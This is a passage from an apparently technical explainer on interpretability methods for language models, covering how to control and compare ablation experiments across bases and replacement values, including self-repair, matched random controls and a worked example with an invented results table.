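These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs. Roughly, the theorem works because each activation identifies its input exactly, so an unrestricted map can relabel the activations to make every swap produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn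 such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

Their experiments show that such a map can often be learned. They tried to align Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the names task whose variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the alignment was perfect on test sentences even for models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. But in a small equality network, no flexible map aligned the network with an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, probably because the maps were too small.

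The scores of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only after full training. A high score from a linear map, unlike one from the eight-layer map, was therefore evidence of what this model had learned.

The claim that a network computes a variable is testable only once the researcher says which maps are allowed. Almost any network has some invertible map that reveals the order of the names, but a network with random weights would probably not have one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that carries this order. The limit on allowed bases is therefore part of the hypothesis, just as the choice of Fourier components was a guess about how a network adds. Allowing only rotations is not always enough, because researchers using only rotations also found controlling directions in very wide random networks and in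 a random feed-forward block. The hypothesis must also specify the place in the network and the number of dimensions.

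## Which checks show whether a result depends on the basis?

If a search picks a direction for its effect, ablating that direction will usually have a large effect, and so will ablating the best five of 144 attention heads. Before comparing two bases, an experimenter therefore needs to know how much damage the same procedure does when applied to components that weren't selected for their effect.

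### Matched controls

Other experiments could reuse the controls from Huang's copying experiment in GPT-2 small. On sequences not used to choose them, the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Huang compared this with 1,000 random draws of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 draws of five other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. No draw in either set reached 0.412. Matching the layers was important because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network.

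To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads, and about 8 per cent of random draws did at least as well (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056, and 27 per cent of random draws did at least as well (p = 0.274). The five heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

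These controls average the effects of removing one head at a time, so they miss anything that happens only when several heads are removed together. Like the random controls for outlier coordinates, they also don't match the size of the change. One remedy is to remove only part of the selected component:

x′ = x − tP(x − c),

with t between 0 and 1, chosen so that the average squared change equals that of the random components.

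Li and Subramani compared the circuit with random sets that had the same numbers of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, because a feed-forward block is much larger than a head. For Boolean logic problems, ablating the circuit did little more damage than ablating a matched random set, even though the same heads and blocks recurred in most examples.

### Scores with room to move

GPT-2 small completed 99.5 per cent of the copying sequences correctly and none of the arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on arithmetic therefore could not fall, and its accuracy on copying could fall only if another word became more probable than the correct one. If the correct word's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.50 and no other word exceeds 0.30, accuracy stays the same but the log probability falls by 0.59. For this reason, Huang used log probability to select and test the heads.

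Accuracy can also exaggerate the difference between two bases. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 4 points, and eight neurons contribute 0.5 points each. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 3.5, so the answer is still correct. If a rotated direction carries all eight contributions, removing it reduces the lead to zero. Judged by accuracy, only the direction matters. Measuring the change in the lead shows that the eight neurons share the direction's effect equally.

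A continuous score is still hard to interpret when the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small never gives the right sum, so a change in the sum's log probability may not reflect damage to any ability to add. This makes arithmetic a weak comparison task for Huang's specificity test.

### Removing components together

Removing an important component alone can have little effect because later components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's attention output with its value from other prompts, then compared the change in the top answer's score when everything else stayed fixed (the direct effect) with the change when later layers recomputed (the total effect). For ablations in the middle layers, later layers restored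 about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, and some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Part of it arose because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. They estimate that this offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

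The amount of rescaling depends on the replacement value. For one head, at the tokens where it mattered most, the vector shrank every time under zero ablation and 91 per cent of the time under resampling. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for compensating components in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by removing the main components first, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. They tested this on the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Removing three of these heads changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. As in Erramilli's experiment, removing eight known backup heads as well did far more damage than the sum of the individual effects, in this case 1.9 times as much.

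When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by growth in effect, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. With the best ranking based on the intact model, the figure was 67 per cent. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in damage, change in output and depth. Removing these sets instead of the Name Movers gave 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to any damage of similar size.

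This method requires the experimenter to already know the main components. It can also miss backups that substitute for each other, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

A small effect from a single removal does not prove that self-repair took place. Khemais constructs cases in which several components simply contribute to the same result. Suppose the answer depends on the sign of a score. Three components each add −0.5 to the score and a constant adds 0.5, so the score is −1. On the partner input, each component adds 1 instead. Swapping in any one partner value raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Deleting any one component raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same even though the other components have not changed. To demonstrate repair, an experimenter has to show that the other components' contributions changed.

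Even then, the change may not be a special response to damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal weakens that opposition instead of switching on a backup. In four chat models judging statements true or false, they moved one or two important neurons in steps from their values on one version of a statement to those on the opposite version. They measured 81 later neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. For 68 of these, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion to the step. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

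The same scale helps explain why different replacement values give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true version of a statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 moves it past 1, the value a full swap would give, on the true version and strengthens the "false" signal on the false version.

A change of basis can hide redundancy or create it. Suppose two neurons both have the value 1, and a later layer adds them but caps the result at 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both gives 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the whole sum in one direction, so removing that direction alone gives 0, which hides the redundancy.

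Now suppose one neuron is 2, its neighbour is 0, and the later layer's output depends only on the first neuron, again capped at 1. Removing the first neuron changes the output from 1 to 0. But removing either rotated direction lowers that neuron only to 1, which leaves the output unchanged, so a single indispensable neuron looks like a redundant pair of directions.

Rotation within one layer cannot merge a component with its backup in a later layer. Measuring large units can also hide compensation. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the final layer respond slightly to an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out, so measuring the whole block would miss most of this activity.

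### Swapping and deleting the same component

Using two interventions on one component can help distinguish the information it carries from the constant support it provides. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced the output of each attention or feed-forward block at the last token with its value from a similar prompt, and separately with zero. If Y is the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer and Y′ is the lead after the intervention, they compute

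S = average of (Y − Y′)² / (2 × variance of Y).

This adapts Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among its inputs. S for swapping minus S for zeroing is positive when wrong information does more damage than no information.

On factual questions in GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward block ranked first of 24 blocks by this method but ninth by zero ablation. The researchers then varied the source of the swapped value to see what information the block carried. When both the subject and the relation (such as citizenship) differed, S was 0.214. Keeping the relation the same reduced S to 0.081, while keeping the subject the same reduced it only to 0.172. For attention in layer 9, keeping the subject the same reduced S from 0.067 to 0.014, and keeping the relation the same made little difference. The first feed-forward block therefore seems to carry mainly the relation and layer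 9 attention mainly the subject, a difference that zeroing the blocks could not have revealed.

With a linear readout and an independent source prompt, the earlier formulas give squared errors of 2σ² for swapping and μ² + σ² for zeroing. The swapping error minus the zeroing error is σ² − μ², which is positive only when the component's standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean. A block may contain one direction that carries information and another with a large constant value, which could make the difference negative for the whole block, so the comparison is worth repeating along axes inside the block.

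### The same circuit on other inputs

A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, while their neuron circuits were specific but not consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of dictionary features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

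The scoring method also changed the circuits. For heads and blocks, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components, while the circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks shared 56 per cent. Researchers who change the scoring method along with the basis therefore can't attribute a difference between circuits to the basis.

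Two circuits with few parts in common may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixed set. In the largest model, circuits for different ranges shared 37 per cent of their connections, but repeated extractions for the same range shared only 39 per cent. The researchers then took the core that all the circuits shared and added the connections unique to one range. Across the models, this improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the original range.

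To check that their tests could detect a real difference, researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the model used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference.

The shared core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection from the selected components instead of only the selected connections.

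These results came from resampling. Under zero ablation, the small advantage on a circuit's own frequency range disappeared, but in the three largest models accuracy was already close to zero, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the largest model the other ranges received only 66 per cent of the benefit, so this check does not rule out some specialisation.

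### One finding, two bases, two replacement values

Suppose a researcher finds that mean-ablating five neurons in one layer weakens a model's preference for the correct verb. To check whether this depends on the basis or the replacement value, the researcher can repeat the experiment with principal components of the same MLP activations, using both zero and the mean:

1. Split the sentences into two halves. Fix the score (the gap in log probability between the two verbs), the token position and the number of components.
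2. Compute the mean activation on the first half. Express the same zero vector and the same mean vector in both sets of coordinates.
3. For each combination of basis and replacement value, rank the components on the first half by the same method and keep the top five.
4. On the second half, ablate the five together. Compare the result with random sets of five from the same basis, using t to match the size of the change.
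5. Replace the layer's whole activation with the reference vector. Both bases must give the same result, because removing every axis leaves x′ = c. If they differ, the code has a mistake or the reference vectors are not the same.

In these invented results, the gap is 3.0 in the intact model, and the table shows how much it drops after each full ablation. Ablating the selected neurons also does more damage than ablating random sets matched for size.

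| Axes | Replacement | Selected five | Random five | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Zero | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Neurons | Mean | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Principal components | Zero | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Principal components | Mean | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The effect is concentrated in a few neurons but not in a few principal components. It also appears under mean ablation, so the loss of a constant does not explain it. The principal components do contain the information, since removing all of them lowers the gap by 1.5. The researcher could ablate more components until the drop reaches 1.1, then report how many components that took alongside the five neurons.

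Other patterns call for different follow-up tests:

| Where the selected five clearly do more damage than the controls | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | A few components matter in either basis | Check whether the two sets cover the same subspace |
| One basis, both values | The effect is concentrated along those axes | Try more components in the other basis, and random rotations |
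| Both bases, zero only | Later layers need a constant, or zero disrupts them | Fix the normalisation divisor, and try the optimal constant |
| Both bases, mean only | The mean is an unusual value, or the components are normally near zero | Look at the range of values, and resample |
| None | The layer is unused, its effect is spread out, or later components compensate | Check the whole-layer result, then remove later components too |
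| Any other pattern | The effect depends on the axes and the replacement value together | Measure how much of the mean vector lies along the selected axes |

Agreement across all four combinations is weaker evidence if the two sets of five axes span nearly the same subspace, because the researcher has then run almost the same ablation twice. The researcher can check this by summing the squared cosines between every axis in one set and every axis in the other, then dividing by five. The result is 1 if the two subspaces are identical, and averages 5/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space.
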